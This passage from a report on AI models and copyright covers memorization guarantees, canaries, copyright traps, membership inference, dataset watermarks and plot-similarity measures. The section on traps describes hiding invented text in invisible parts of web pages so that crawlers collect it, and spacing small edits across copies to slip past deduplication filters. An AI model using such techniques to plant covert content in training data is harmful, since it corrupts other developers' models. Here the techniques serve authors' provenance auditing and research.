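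Suppose the safe model has a one in four chance of matching the novelist at each word. Its chance of matching 45 words in a row is then 1 in 2⁹⁰, or about one in a billion billion billion. If k is 10, the released model can be at most 1,024 times as likely to do so, which is still about one in a trillion trillion. If k is 90, the released model may produce the passage every time without breaking the condition. The guarantee is therefore useful only when k is much smaller than the number of bits in the passage, and a short phrase has few bits even if it is distinctive.

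Vyas and colleagues also show how to build such a model. They split the training data in two, so that each work is in only one half, and train a model on each half. The combined model gives every output the lower of the two models' probabilities, with the results rescaled to add up to 1. If the scroll novel is in one half, the model trained on the other half almost never produces its sentences, so the combined model doesn't either. A more practical version generates text with an ordinary model and discards any output that is more than 2ᵏ times as probable as it is under at least one of the two models trained on the halves.

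Copying text from the prompt doesn't count against the released model. If a user pastes in the scroll passage and asks for a copy, the safe model will copy it too, so the ratio stays near 1. Vyas and colleagues compare this to pasting text into a word processor. The 2026 dispute over short fragments lacked this kind of control, a model that had never seen the books but received the same summaries.

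### How a guaranteed model can still copy

Cohen (2025) proves in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that a near access-free model can reproduce a work word for word. One proof relies on the rescaling. Suppose the half-trained model that saw the scroll novel outputs the passage every time it is given a bare list of the novel's ideas (a scroll, an impatient brother, an unhappy dog). The other, which never saw the novel, gives the passage a probability of 1 in 2⁹⁰. The combined model takes the lower probability for each output, so the passage gets 1 in 2⁹⁰ and everything else gets zero, because the first model never produces anything else. Rescaling then raises the passage's probability to 1. The condition still technically holds, but with a k of 90 for that prompt.

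Keeping k small for every prompt doesn't solve the problem, because the guarantee covers one answer at a time. Cohen constructs a model whose individual answers look almost like fair coin tosses, but whose slight biases encode the training data. A user who asks enough questions can rebuild all the training data. Both models are mathematical constructions, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still give useful protection in many natural settings. Cohen also reviews an experiment in which a supposedly protected image model, prompted with a training image's caption, produced an infringing picture 0.4 percent of the time. When the attacker generated many pictures and kept the one closest to the original, the rate rose to 13.6 percent.

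Cohen's alternative brings in the user. It borrows from clean-room design, in which engineers build a compatible product from a description of what it must do, without having seen the original. The definition compares two situations:

1. In the clean room, the user works with a model trained after someone has removed the protected work and everything that derives from it, including copies and adaptations. The chance that the user still produces something substantially similar to the work, or to any other work the model had no access to, is at most β.
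2. In the real world, the same user works with the actual model. The chance of producing something substantially similar to any copyrighted work is at most κ.

A training method is (κ, β)-clean if every user who meets the first limit also meets the second. A user who types in the scroll passage and asks for a copy would get one in the clean room too, so that user is to blame. Someone who asks only for a scene about workmen near Vesuvius would almost never get output A in the clean room, so if the real model produces it, the model is at fault.

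Cohen shows that one existing technique, differential privacy, provides this protection under certain conditions. Training is differentially private if adding or removing any single item changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance. No more than one item in the dataset may derive from any copyrighted work, a condition that Cohen calls "golden". Under those conditions:

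> κ ≈ e^ε × N × β

N is the number of copyrighted works in the data. With ε at 5 and 200,000 works, the multiplier is about 30 million. Someone writing a wedding toast who accepts a 10 percent risk of copying would need a β of about 3 × 10⁻⁹. A bestselling novelist who accepts a one in a billion risk would need about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. Cohen's rounded figures are looser, at 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁵, but they don't follow from the formula. Cohen guesses that a conscientious person could achieve a β between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹. By that guess, the toast writer could barely meet the formula's requirement and the novelist could not. Cohen concedes that nobody, including the user, can check a user's β.

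### Whether copyright can be reduced to privacy

Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2023), in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?*, object to using this kind of guarantee as a legal standard. Privacy protects content, while copyright protects only expression and deliberately leaves ideas and facts for others to use. So a test of whether a model's output depends on a work is too strict, because it counts lawful influence as well as copying. The test is also too lenient when the model never trained on a novel but did train on another text that reproduces parts of it. The comparison then finds no dependence on the novel, even if the output contains its sentences.

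*Nash v. CBS* illustrates the first point. If only one model had trained on Nash's book about John Dillinger, it would be far better than other models at repeating his theory that the gangster survived. Counterfactual memorization would be high, but the court held that anyone could use the theory.

Vyas and colleagues had already drawn some of this distinction between privacy and copyright. They note that leaking a few bits of information can seriously breach privacy but is unlikely to infringe copyright. Their definition also restricts only what a model outputs, so a model whose weights encode its whole training set would fail a test of differential privacy but could pass theirs if it never produced the text. Elkin-Koren and colleagues prove in response that choosing more flexible "safe" models doesn't help much. If the safe model for one protected work may learn from that work, the safe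 models for all the other works must show that work's influence too.

Cohen agrees that copyright can't be reduced to privacy but calls this objection a straw man, because nobody proposes replacing the law with a formula. Developers can use a condition that is too strict, since meeting it still prevents infringement, but not one that is too lenient. The clean room therefore excludes derivative works as well as the original.

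Katherine Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann raise a more damaging legal objection, which Cohen quotes. A defendant who copied the plaintiff's work can't escape liability by showing that the same text would have reached them through another source. Cohen accepts this. If an output is substantially similar to a training document, the defendant had access to that document, even if another model might have written the same thing. These guarantees can still make such outputs rare.

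The objections are weaker when the comparison is used as evidence. If a plaintiff shows that output A is a trillion times less probable under a model trained without the novel, that is good evidence of where the words came from, and a court can still decide separately whether those words are protected. Elkin-Koren and colleagues themselves see some promise in treating a breach of the near access-free condition as a reason to look more closely.

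### What is left after the book is gone

Even after a book's file is deleted from the training data, a model can still learn the book's content from reviews that quote it, study guides that summarize it, sequels by fans, and pirated copies on other websites. Because of sources like these, a retrained model could still complete many 50-token sequences after researchers had removed every exact copy of them from its training data.

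How much text to remove from the training data depends on the claim. If an author accuses a developer of training on a pirated file of a novel, only that file should be removed, because the comparison needs to measure what the file contributed. If the author claims that the model's output copies the novel, quotations from it must be removed too, because a sentence the model learned from a review is still the novelist's. For this second claim, a small difference after removing only the file would be very weak evidence, because both models could have learned the same sentences from quotations.

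The broader removal requires someone to decide which texts derive from the novel. Cohen considers this feasible but expensive for tens of thousands of items, and hopeless for the training data of a large model. The broader removal also takes out facts. A model trained without any writing about *Harry Potter* would reproduce neither Rowling's sentences nor the names of the four school houses, so the score would count both as memorization.

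Comparing models this way also takes a lot of computation. The Hubble models took 200,000 hours of processor time, or more than four months on the team's 64 processors. Their largest training set was 500 billion tokens, while Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Tiwari and colleagues needed 50 training runs to check 50 short sequences on a model with 124 million parameters. A developer could in principle retrain its own model without a disputed book, but Zhang and colleagues found that comparing a single pair of models is too noisy to measure the effect of one document. So few runs would clearly show only a very large effect, such as a model reciting whole chapters when trained with the book and nothing when trained without it.

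### Influence spread over many documents

The comparison can also show how much a training document improves predictions on new documents, which Zhang and colleagues call counterfactual influence. They found the strongest influence between nearly identical texts. A Reuters report on archaeologists in an Israeli cave had an influence of 0.38 on another copy of itself. The influence was 0.12 between two versions of a news agency story about Pope Benedict's memoirs, and 0.07 between two reports of the same ice hockey game with slightly different wording. Below 0.02, the researchers could see no connection between the documents. When there were many similar documents, the influence was split among them, so each had little.

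For a typical new document, no single training document mattered much. The same seems to be true of text that models write. Zhang and colleagues examined 24,576 articles generated by Grover, an earlier model trained on news, and the highest influence scores were about half those for human-written articles. This evidence is weak because they scored only part of Grover's training data and the sample of articles was small.

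Similarly, Dai and Gifford reported in *Nature Communications* in August 2026 that many outputs of image models are unattributable, meaning that no particular training image is responsible for them. The same should hold for text when thousands of documents each add a little to an output, because removing any one of them changes almost nothing. Output C, which combines widely known history with ordinary storytelling, is probably unattributable too.

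Text has one advantage over images for this purpose because each word has its own probability, so a researcher can compare the two models at every point in an output. Most of a ten-page story might be equally probable whether or not the scroll novel was in the training data, while one sentence about a dog is far more probable if it was. Averaging over the whole story would hide that difference.

An output can be unoriginal even when it can't be attributed to any one document. If a thousand websites quote the sentence about the dog, deleting any one of them makes no difference, so by that test no document is responsible. Deleting all thousand would probably make the sentence disappear. To detect this, the researcher has to remove documents in groups and know in advance which ones belong together.

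## Planted texts and statistical tests of training data

Few authors can retrain a model without their book. A test that any author can use is to change the book before publishing it. Makers of maps, dictionaries and directories have long added invented entries, such as a street that doesn't exist, because a rival who reprints one must have copied it.

Rural Telephone Service, a phone company in Kansas, put fictitious subscribers into its white pages. Feist Publications took Rural's listings for a larger directory after Rural refused to license them. Of the 46,878 listings in Feist's 1983 directory, 1,309 were identical to Rural's, including four for the fictitious subscribers.

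Those four listings proved copying, since Feist could not have found nonexistent subscribers through its own research. The other 1,305 prove little by themselves, because anyone who asked the residents for their numbers would have got the same answers. Rural won in the district court and on appeal, but the Supreme Court reversed in *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co.* (1991). It held that names, towns and phone numbers are facts and that listing them alphabetically takes no originality, so although Feist had copied the listings, it had taken nothing that copyright protects.

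Feist printed the invented subscribers where anyone could read them, but a language model may never output a planted text it trained on. The only trace may be a slight rise in the probability the model gives that text, which has to be measured.

### Canaries and exposure

A canary is a unique text that someone plants in data. If a model later reproduces or recognizes the text, that shows the model was trained on the data. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) used canaries to help developers test whether their own models would leak private data, such as credit card numbers in emails.

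In one experiment, researchers added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a small collection of financial news and trained a model on it. They then calculated the probability the model assigned to that sentence with each of the billion possible nine-digit numbers. The planted number ranked first, with about 15 times the probability of the second, 281265117, which differs by one digit.

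The comparison with other numbers is essential. Any decent model finds "Mary had a little lamb" more probable than "correct horse battery staple", even if it trained only on the second, so a raw probability says little about memory. The billion alternatives are all equally odd, and only one was in the data. Carlini and colleagues turn the planted number's rank into a score they call exposure:

> exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the planted canary)

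With a billion possibilities, the first term is 29.9. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so a canary that ranks first has an exposure of 29.9, the maximum. A model that never saw the canary could put it anywhere in the list, so each rank also has a probability of arising by luck:

| Rank among 1 billion | Exposure | Chance of ranking at least this high by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1,000 | 19.9 | 1 in 1 million |
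| 1 million | 10.0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 500 million | 1.0 | 1 in 2 |

Each extra point of exposure halves the probability that a canary would rank that high by luck. The maximum exposure depends on the number of possible canaries, so 10 is about the maximum for a canary drawn from 1,000 possibilities but about a third of the maximum for one drawn from a billion.

A high exposure doesn't mean that the model will output the canary. After "The random number is", the model's most probable next digit was 0, but the planted number starts with 2, so greedy decoding would not have produced it. Researchers still measure exposure and output separately. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), for example, planted secret codes in fine-tuning data, measured their exposure, and counted how often the model's answers contained them.

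Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, a Google product that suggests how to finish sentences in emails. They planted short phrases of randomly chosen words among a billion training sequences. Phrases that appeared only once or so had negligible exposure. Even a phrase planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, which made it about 1,000 times as probable as a random alternative but still unlikely to be suggested.

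### Copyright traps

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, tested the method as a tool for authors. They worked with the team training CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens of English, French and code. Before training, they inserted a different invented passage, or trap, into each of thousands of out-of-copyright books. The traps were 25, 50 or 100 tokens long, and each appeared between 1 and 1,000 times at random points in its book. They made a second set of traps in the same way and kept it out of the training data.

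Their best test uses the model's loss, which measures how improbable each token is, on average, according to the model, and is low for familiar text. They divided this by the loss of a second model that hadn't trained on the traps, to adjust for passages that any model would find easy to predict. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen planted trap looks more familiar by this ratio than a randomly chosen omitted one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

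| Trap length | Planted once | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 50 tokens | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 100 tokens | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

Only long traps repeated very often left a clear trace. The best result came from inserting a 100-token trap 1,000 times, which adds 100,000 tokens to a book. The average book in the collection had 98,000 tokens, so the traps roughly doubled its length. A novelist couldn't publish a book like that, but a website might be able to use the method because its publisher can hide text from readers. Meeus and colleagues put a trap in an invisible part of a web page and confirmed that a standard crawler, a program that collects web pages in bulk, picked it up.

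A score of 0.75 is also too weak to prove much about a single book. If the familiarity scores follow bell curves of equal width, a test that wrongly accuses a developer only 1 percent of the time would catch about 8 percent of the planted traps. A publisher with ten books could combine the scores of ten different traps, and the same test would then catch about three-quarters of such cases.

Among the longest and most repeated traps, strangely worded ones also scored higher than ordinary-sounding ones, at 0.8 compared with about 0.65. Using the book's own words instead of invented text didn't help. A real 50-token excerpt repeated 100 times scored 0.49.

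### Altered copies and data filters

Traps depend on repetition, but developers routinely remove repeated text before training. Most remove whole duplicate documents, so a trap inside a unique book survives. Some also delete any string of 50 or more tokens that occurs more than once, which would remove nearly every copy of a 100-token trap.

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, looked for a way round this by changing a few words in each copy. They gave CroissantLLM further training on 100 books, each with ten copies of a 100-token trap. With exact copies the detection score was 0.90, and with a single copy it was 0.59. When they replaced four tokens in each altered copy, the score fell only to 0.87. Even with 32 tokens replaced it was 0.68. (These scores are higher than in the original experiment, despite far fewer copies, because the traps were competing with 9 million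 tokens and not 3 trillion.)

Four replacements are enough to get past the 50-token filter if they are spread out. Suppose the trap is divided into four blocks of 25 tokens and one token is replaced in each. The longest possible unchanged stretch is then 48 tokens, which occurs when the replacements fall on the first token of one block and the last token of the next.

In a larger study, *The mosaic memory of large language models* (2026), the same three researchers measured how much altered copies of a passage add to a model's memorization of the original. In four small models, a copy with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced added 60% to 65% as much as an exact copy, so two altered copies added more than one exact copy. A copy with half its tokens replaced added 13% to 19% as much. Such copies are common in ordinary training data. In SlimPajama, a public collection from which duplicate documents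 had already been removed, a passage with 1,000 exact copies had on average another 3,000 that differed by no more than ten edits.

The same effect helps explain why models can complete passages from ordinary books after a developer has deleted the exact copies. The effect seems to depend more on shared words than on shared meaning, at least in models of this size. Replacing tokens with sensible alternatives produced only slightly more memorization than replacing them with random ones. This may change with scale, since *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) reports that documents with the same meaning, such as translations, act more and more like exact duplicates as models become more capable.

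Other filters threaten traps less than deduplication does. Meeus and colleagues found that two common kinds, simple rules and a check for improbable text, did not remove their traps. A developer determined to remove planted text is harder to guard against, and Meeus and colleagues acknowledge that publishing their method makes evasion easier.

### Membership inference

Most books contain no planted text, so researchers have tried to detect training on them with statistics. A membership inference test estimates whether a given text was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced the idea for programs that sort records into categories, and showed that these programs often behave differently on records they were trained on. For a language model, the simplest test measures the loss on the text and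 classifies the text as training data if the loss is below some threshold.

Two published methods looked successful on books and papers, scoring 0.86 on one large language model and 0.88 on another, GPT-3. Meeus and colleagues ran both on CroissantLLM, using books without traps, and got 0.51 and 0.52. They attributed the drop to the model, which is small for the amount of text it trained on and so memorizes less.

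The drop may have another cause. Many earlier tests shared the WikiMIA benchmark's flaw of comparing texts from before and after a model's training cutoff, which differ in date and often in topic. Shilov and colleagues note that later work attributed much of the field's success to such differences. Meeus and colleagues avoided this flaw by splitting one collection of books at random, so the two groups differed only in whether the model had trained on them. Both causes probably contributed to the drop, but the experiment doesn't show how much each did.

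Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests that correctly identified a training item often also flagged similar items the model had not trained on. They imagine an auditor who tells a judge that a company used certain data unlawfully. The company replies by running the auditor's test on similar items it never used, and the test flags those as well.

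### The unknown error rate

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that no improvement to these tests would let them prove that a model trained on a given work. To convince a judge, an author has to show that the test result would be very unlikely if the model had not trained on the work. That requires knowing how the same model would have behaved without it, and an outsider can't retrain the model to find out because they don't know the training data or method.

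So researchers estimate the false positive rate from other texts instead. Zhang, Das and colleagues show why this fails even if those texts are perfectly chosen. Suppose a model that wasn't trained on the scroll novel has, by some accident of training, a 50% chance of predicting it very well, but predicts every other unseen novel poorly. A test that looks for low loss would then give a false alarm on the scroll novel half the time. It would give no false alarms on the other novels, so the author would report a false positive rate of zero.

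One proposed fix is to compare texts published just before and just after a model's training cutoff. Researchers tested OpenLLaMA, an open model, on papers from the month before its cutoff and the month after, and simple programs couldn't tell the two sets apart. But this works only for texts published just before the cutoff, and the most heavily copied texts, which a model is most likely to have memorized, tend to be much older. The official cutoff may also be wrong, and a developer may have collected a particular website a year earlier, in which case none of the tested papers were in the data.

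Another proposed fix is to compare the published text with drafts that the author never released. Zhang, Das and colleagues argue that this fails, using *Harry Potter* as an example. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked the hero's name at random, so that the book could equally well have been about a boy called Leo Osborne. A developer removes every excerpt of the books from its data and trains a model on what remains. The model will still assign a higher probability to the published text than to the same text with "Leo Osborne" in it, because publication filled Wikipedia, reviews and fan sites with references to Harry Potter. The comparison would therefore wrongly indicate that the developer had trained on the books.

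The same reasoning weakens a more familiar kind of evidence. Some authors who sued OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarize their books. A model trained on a book's Wikipedia page, but not on the book itself, might do that too.

This argument is hard to answer for a single ordinary book and a closed model. It is weaker when the effect is very large, and Zhang, Das and colleagues accept that extracting a long passage can prove a model was trained on it. They also accept canaries as proof, provided the author chose them at random.

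### A canary drawn at random

Suppose the publisher of the scroll novel puts the first chapter online. It makes a list of 1,000 meaningless codes, draws one with a random number generator, and hides it in the page. A year later a new model comes out. The publisher places each of the 1,000 codes after the same surrounding text, measures the model's loss on the code, and sorts the codes by loss.

If the model never trained on the page, it knows nothing about which code the publisher drew. It still puts the codes in some order, and it may have quirks that favour some of them, but exactly one comes first. The draw had a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing on that one. More generally:

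> false positive rate ≤ k ÷ number of possible codes

Here k is the lowest rank the publisher will accept as proof. If it accepts any rank in the top 10 of 1,000, the rate is at most 1 percent.

The calculation needs no knowledge of the training data and no second model, because the randomness comes from the publisher's draw, not from the training. Text that happens to be easy to predict defeated the ordinary test, but it doesn't invalidate this one. A model might assign an unusually high probability to a code that was not in its training data, but this would cause a false positive only if the publisher happened to draw that code. Developers who randomly insert passages into their own training data rely on the same principle.

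The guarantee holds only under two conditions. First, the draw must be random, and the publisher should be able to prove that it made the draw and fixed the list before the model existed. Second, the code must stay out of other texts. A memorable invented name could spread through reviews, as Harry Potter's did, but nobody quotes a string of random characters hidden in a web page. If a pirate site copies the whole page, though, it copies the code too. The test then shows that the model trained on a copy, but not where the developer got it.

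The 1 in 1,000 is the chance of this ranking if the code was absent from the training data, not the chance that the code was absent. A publisher that plants codes in 1,000 articles should expect about one to rank first by luck even if none of the articles were in the training data. Reporting only that one would show nothing, so the publisher has to decide beforehand which tests to run and report them all.

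A code that ranks in the middle also shows little. The developer may have filtered out the code or never collected the page, or the model may have trained on the code too few times to learn it, as with most of the traps in CroissantLLM.

### Watermarks for closed models

Ranking codes requires the probabilities a model gives to text, which most commercial chatbots don't reveal. Several recent methods spread a fainter signal, called a watermark, across a whole collection of texts.

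In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) plant a signal in the texts and look for it in the model's ordinary output. They draw 250 pairs of common words at random and keep the list secret. A language model then lightly edits the texts so that the two words of a pair appear together more often than usual. To test a suspect model, they ask it for 20,000 pieces of text and compare the secret pairs with all the pairs they didn't draw. If 10 percent of all possible pairs occur together unusually often in the output, a model that never saw the texts should show the effect in about 25 of the 250 secret pairs, and the chance of 50 or more is about two in a million. As with the codes, the error rate follows from the random draw.

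They tested this on four small models that had been trained further on 1,000 edited exam questions. With the false-alarm rate set at 5 percent, they detected the watermark in 58 of 60 runs. *Leave No TRACE* (2025), which rewrites the whole text with a secret key and also needs only the model's output, succeeded in 36 of 60. When the edited questions made up only 0.7 percent of the further training, only the two larger models still showed the signal.

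This study did not test a full training run, where planted text would make up a far smaller share of the data. *Perturb Your Data* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2025) reports detecting paraphrased texts that made up less than 0.001 percent of the training data, but its method needs the model's probabilities. Huang and colleagues ran a rival watermarking method, STAMP, on models that had never seen the marked data and found that it could raise false alarms more often than its stated rate.

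Watermarks suit exam questions and databases better than novels, because a novelist would have to let a machine change words throughout the book. According to an automated judge, editing changed the answers to about 4 percent of one set of questions, which the owner of a test might tolerate. A developer can also destroy the signal by thoroughly rewriting the text before training, and Huang and colleagues accept that no watermark can survive this.

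### From the training data to the output

If the publisher's code ranks first and the developer can't explain why, the model very probably trained on the page with the first chapter of the scroll novel. That is strong evidence of access and would defeat a claim that the developer never used the text.

For output B, the code can't show whether the dog that snorted soot came from the novel, or whether the retelling takes enough of the author's chosen details to infringe. The result would be the same if the model had written only output C, which takes nothing protected. Similarly, the four invented subscribers in Feist didn't show whether a phone listing is protected. Even a trap in the same paragraph as the dog would show only that the model had seen that paragraph.

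No one can plant a code in a book that developers have already collected. An author could add one to a new edition, but it would detect only later training on that edition. For the titles in Books3, the evidence has to come from what people can get a model to reproduce and from the texts it writes.

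## Similarity of plot, structure and style

Output B has the same events as the scroll novel, in the same order, but almost none of its wording. Researchers call this non-literal copying, and measuring it requires comparing what happens in the two texts. A planted code can show that a model trained on the novel, but not how much of the novel output B copies.

### Matching events and characters

The most direct method breaks the source into a list of events and looks for each one in the output. The scroll passage might give this list:

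1. A man carries a scroll out of a tunnel in his hat, as if it were eggs.
2. His brother wants to read the first line before supper.
3. They slide a butter knife under the edge.
4. The scroll falls apart in their laps.
5. The dog sneezes black all evening.

Output B contains all five if a cap and a kitchen knife count as matches. Output C contains part of the fourth, because an earlier scroll fell to ash when the antiquaries tried to unwind it.

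Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024) automated this comparison in *CopyBench* and also tested for literal copying. For the literal test, they gave models 200 words from one of 16 copyrighted books and counted the continuation as a copy if its ROUGE-L score against the book's next 50 words was above 0.8. For the non-literal test, they chose 118 copyrighted novels with CliffsNotes study guides and had GPT-4 list about 20 important events from each guide's plot summary. They then gave the model under test the opening of a story based on one of these events and asked it to write an original story.

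A smaller model, Flan-T5-XL, then checked whether the story mentioned each event, while a program searched for the characters' names. A story counted as event copying if it matched more than five events, and as character copying if it named more than three of the novel's characters, excluding any mentioned in the prompt.

| Model | Literal copying | Event copying | Character copying |
|---|---|---|---|
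| Llama 2 7B | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.4% | 4.0% | 10.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3 70B, trained as an assistant | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.4% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

Within each Llama family, the larger model did more copying of every kind. Llama 3 8B almost never copied a book's text but copied a book's events in about 2 percent of its stories. Chen and colleagues also tried a filter that stops a model from completing any n-gram found in the protected books. It cut Llama 3 70B's literal copying from 10.5 to 0.6 percent, but event copying stayed at 7.2 percent. Such a filter would not block output B.

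The event counts contain many errors. Judged against human annotations, Flan-T5-XL found 87 percent of the events, but only 68 percent of the events it reported were really there. A story that just passes the threshold with six reported events therefore has about four real ones on average. Name matching was much more accurate (93 percent of the reported names were correct), but it needs the exact name, so it would miss a character renamed from Tommaso to Pietro. All 118 novels are also well known, so there are no unseen books to show how often an ordinary story matches by chance.

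Later work has improved parts of the method. *Multilingual in Name Only?* (2026), a study of AI writing in Urdu, uses a model to compare stories. The model extracts four to eight plot events without names, counts how many recur in the same causal order, and matches characters by their role in the story. Progress on preventing non-literal copying has been slower. *CopyShield* (2026) compared three defences on two small models and concluded that selectively suppressing non-literal copying is still the main open problem.

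No one seems to have published results from the full CopyBench test on the leading models of 2026. Most of the evidence on newer models is about wording. *StoryScope* (2026) compared stories by five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with human stories and flagged only 352 of 50,672 pairs for suspicious shared wording. Ahmed and colleagues noticed that all four commercial models they tested also retold plots in new words, but did not count how often.

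### Embeddings and model judges

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity, the usual score for comparing two embeddings, is 1 when they point in the same direction. It doesn't depend on shared words, so it can detect a paraphrase. But it reduces the comparison to one number, and outputs B and C might both score high against the novel just because all three are about fragile scrolls near Vesuvius.

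*SemEval-2026 Task 4* (Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues, 2026) tested how well programs judge which of two plots is more like a third. In its example, the third plot is that Anna loses her purse and Dan returns it. In one option, Brian loses his backpack and finds it himself. In the other, Alex loses an engagement ring and Karen returns it. The correct answer is the plot about Alex, even though a backpack is more like a purse than a ring is.

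Guessing would score 50 percent on this test. Counting shared words scored 56 percent, three embedding models scored between 58 and 67 percent, and GPT-4o-mini scored 67 percent. The organizers made the test hard by keeping only questions on which two language models had disagreed. People also struggled with these questions. Their agreement was 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they chose whichever story came first 58 percent of the time.

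On more ordinary stories, automatic methods agree with people almost as often as people agree with each other. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) found that two people gave the same answer 86 percent of the time. GPT-5 agreed with people 81 percent of the time, and embeddings agreed 82 percent of the time when GPT-5 first reduced each story to its themes, actions and outcomes. But the embeddings were no better than chance at deciding which of two models' stories was closer to a human one.

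A model judges similarity better when asked a narrow question. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 whether a story contained a particular plot segment, ignoring names, objects and dates. On 20 pairs of segments, its answers correlated at 0.85 with the average human answer, against 0.50 for embeddings and at most 0.33 for two n-gram measures. Twenty pairs is a small sample, but the yes-or-no answer also shows what the two texts share, which a similarity score does not.

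Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, built an AI judge based on EU copyright law. For each pair of texts, GPT-5-nano grades ten aspects, such as plot structure, narrative voice and stock elements, on a five-step scale. It gave the expected grade at least 92 percent of the time on every aspect, but the researchers tested it on only 50 pairs, which they wrote themselves, and involved no legal experts. The test shows that the AI judge can follow its instructions, but not whether a court would agree with its grades.

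Their main experiment has a similar weakness. They trained a small Llama model on old Dutch books until it recited them. Scores for style and content rose from about 0.2 to nearly 1, but scores for shared wording also rose. A word-for-word copy necessarily has the same style and plot, so the higher style and content scores don't show a separate kind of copying.

### Plot elements that many stories share

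Two stories can also match because both follow a convention. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the first part of Franz Kafka's very short story "Give It Up!", in which a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way. Kafka's policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. None of GPT-4's 100 continuations ended like this. The policeman told the man to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18, and 16 of the 100 mentioned a bakery.

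Xu and colleagues measured how often models repeat plot elements, using 100 story prompts and television plots. Their Sui Generis score is high for a plot element that rarely appears when a model continues the same story again. Human stories scored far higher than those by GPT-4 or Meta's LLaMA-3. When LLaMA-3's stories were compared with GPT-4's continuations instead of its own, their scores rose by only 0.6 on the television plots and 1.6 on the story prompts, while the gap to the human stories was more than 6. The two companies' models were therefore repeating much the same plot elements.

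D K and Hatzel found the same pattern in ten newer models. They used an embedding method to compare a model's story with two others on the same prompt, one by a human and one by another model. The human's story was the closer match only 9 to 17 percent of the time. Telling the models to avoid common plots or making their word choice more random did little to change this.

The second left and the bakery that recur in GPT-4's output aren't in Kafka's story, as they would be if GPT-4 were reciting it. Helpful policemen appear in many other stories. A detail that recurs in the output of different models and can't be traced to a single earlier work is most likely something they learned from many texts.

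Repetition alone isn't enough, because memorized passages also recur. The repeated detail has to be compared with particular works. If 40 out of 100 scenes about a scroll near Vesuvius ended with a dog sneezing soot, convention would be a poor explanation, because a scene about a scroll doesn't need a dog.

### Filtration

Even a perfect list of shared events would include some that anyone may use. US courts remove these in a step called filtration, which comes from *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), a dispute over software. *Not All Similarities Are Created Equal* (Hacohen, Haviv and colleagues, 2024) describes how a court separates the work into levels of abstraction before it filters and compares.

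Abstraction comes first because any story can be described at many levels of generality. The scroll scene can be described as impatience ruining a treasure, as two brothers destroying an ancient book because one of them won't wait until after supper, or by details such as the eggs, the butter knife and the dog. In *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930), the court observed that "a great number of patterns of increasing generality" fit any work. The most general patterns are ideas, which copyright doesn't protect.

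For output B, filtration might go like this:

| In the novel | In output B | After filtration |
|---|---|---|
| Diggers find a scroll near Vesuvius | The same | Removed as fact |
| The scroll falls apart when opened | It crumbles | Removed as fact |
| A man comes out of a tunnel with his find | The same | Removed as a stock scene |
| He carries it in his hat, like eggs | In a cap, like something that might hatch | Stays |
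| The brother wants the first line before supper | He won't eat until he knows how the text begins | Probably stays |
| A butter knife | A kitchen knife | Doubtful, since a knife is an obvious tool |
| The dog sneezes black and can't be comforted | The dog snorts soot and whines until bedtime | Stays |

The order of events adds little to the novelist's case, because the scroll could hardly crumble before someone tried to open it. The case would rest mostly on the eggs and the dog, and on how the scene combines them with the supper and the knife. Copyright can protect an original selection and arrangement of common parts. If a court instead excluded each common part separately, it would find nothing left to protect in most novels.

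In *Apple v. Microsoft* (1994), the court gave Apple's screen design such thin copyright protection that only a virtually identical copy would infringe, and Windows was merely similar.

Comparing lists of events skips this filtering step. CopyBench counts a plot event whether it is a stock scene or an invention, and it counts names, which copyright doesn't protect. A story that names four of a novel's characters has almost certainly drawn on that novel, but the names alone don't show that it copied protected expression. This problem is worse for journalism. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), which reuses CopyBench's character test, points out that two news articles can share events and people because those are facts. *CopyJudge* (2025) automates all three of *Altai*'s steps with several models that debate the result, but only for images.

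### Estimating what is generic

Filtration depends on knowing which elements are common, and courts usually decide this case by case. Hacohen and colleagues propose using a generative model to identify common elements. The model is trained on an enormous number of works and tends to reproduce what is frequent in them, so an element it produces readily is probably generic.

They illustrate this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. After "put words in someone's", it gives "mouth" a probability of 0.74. But after "play it by", it ranks "yourself" (0.37) above "ear". "Play it by ear" is just as much a stock phrase, so the example also shows that a low probability doesn't make an expression original.

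Chiba-Okabe and Su (2024), in *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization*, turn the idea into a formula:

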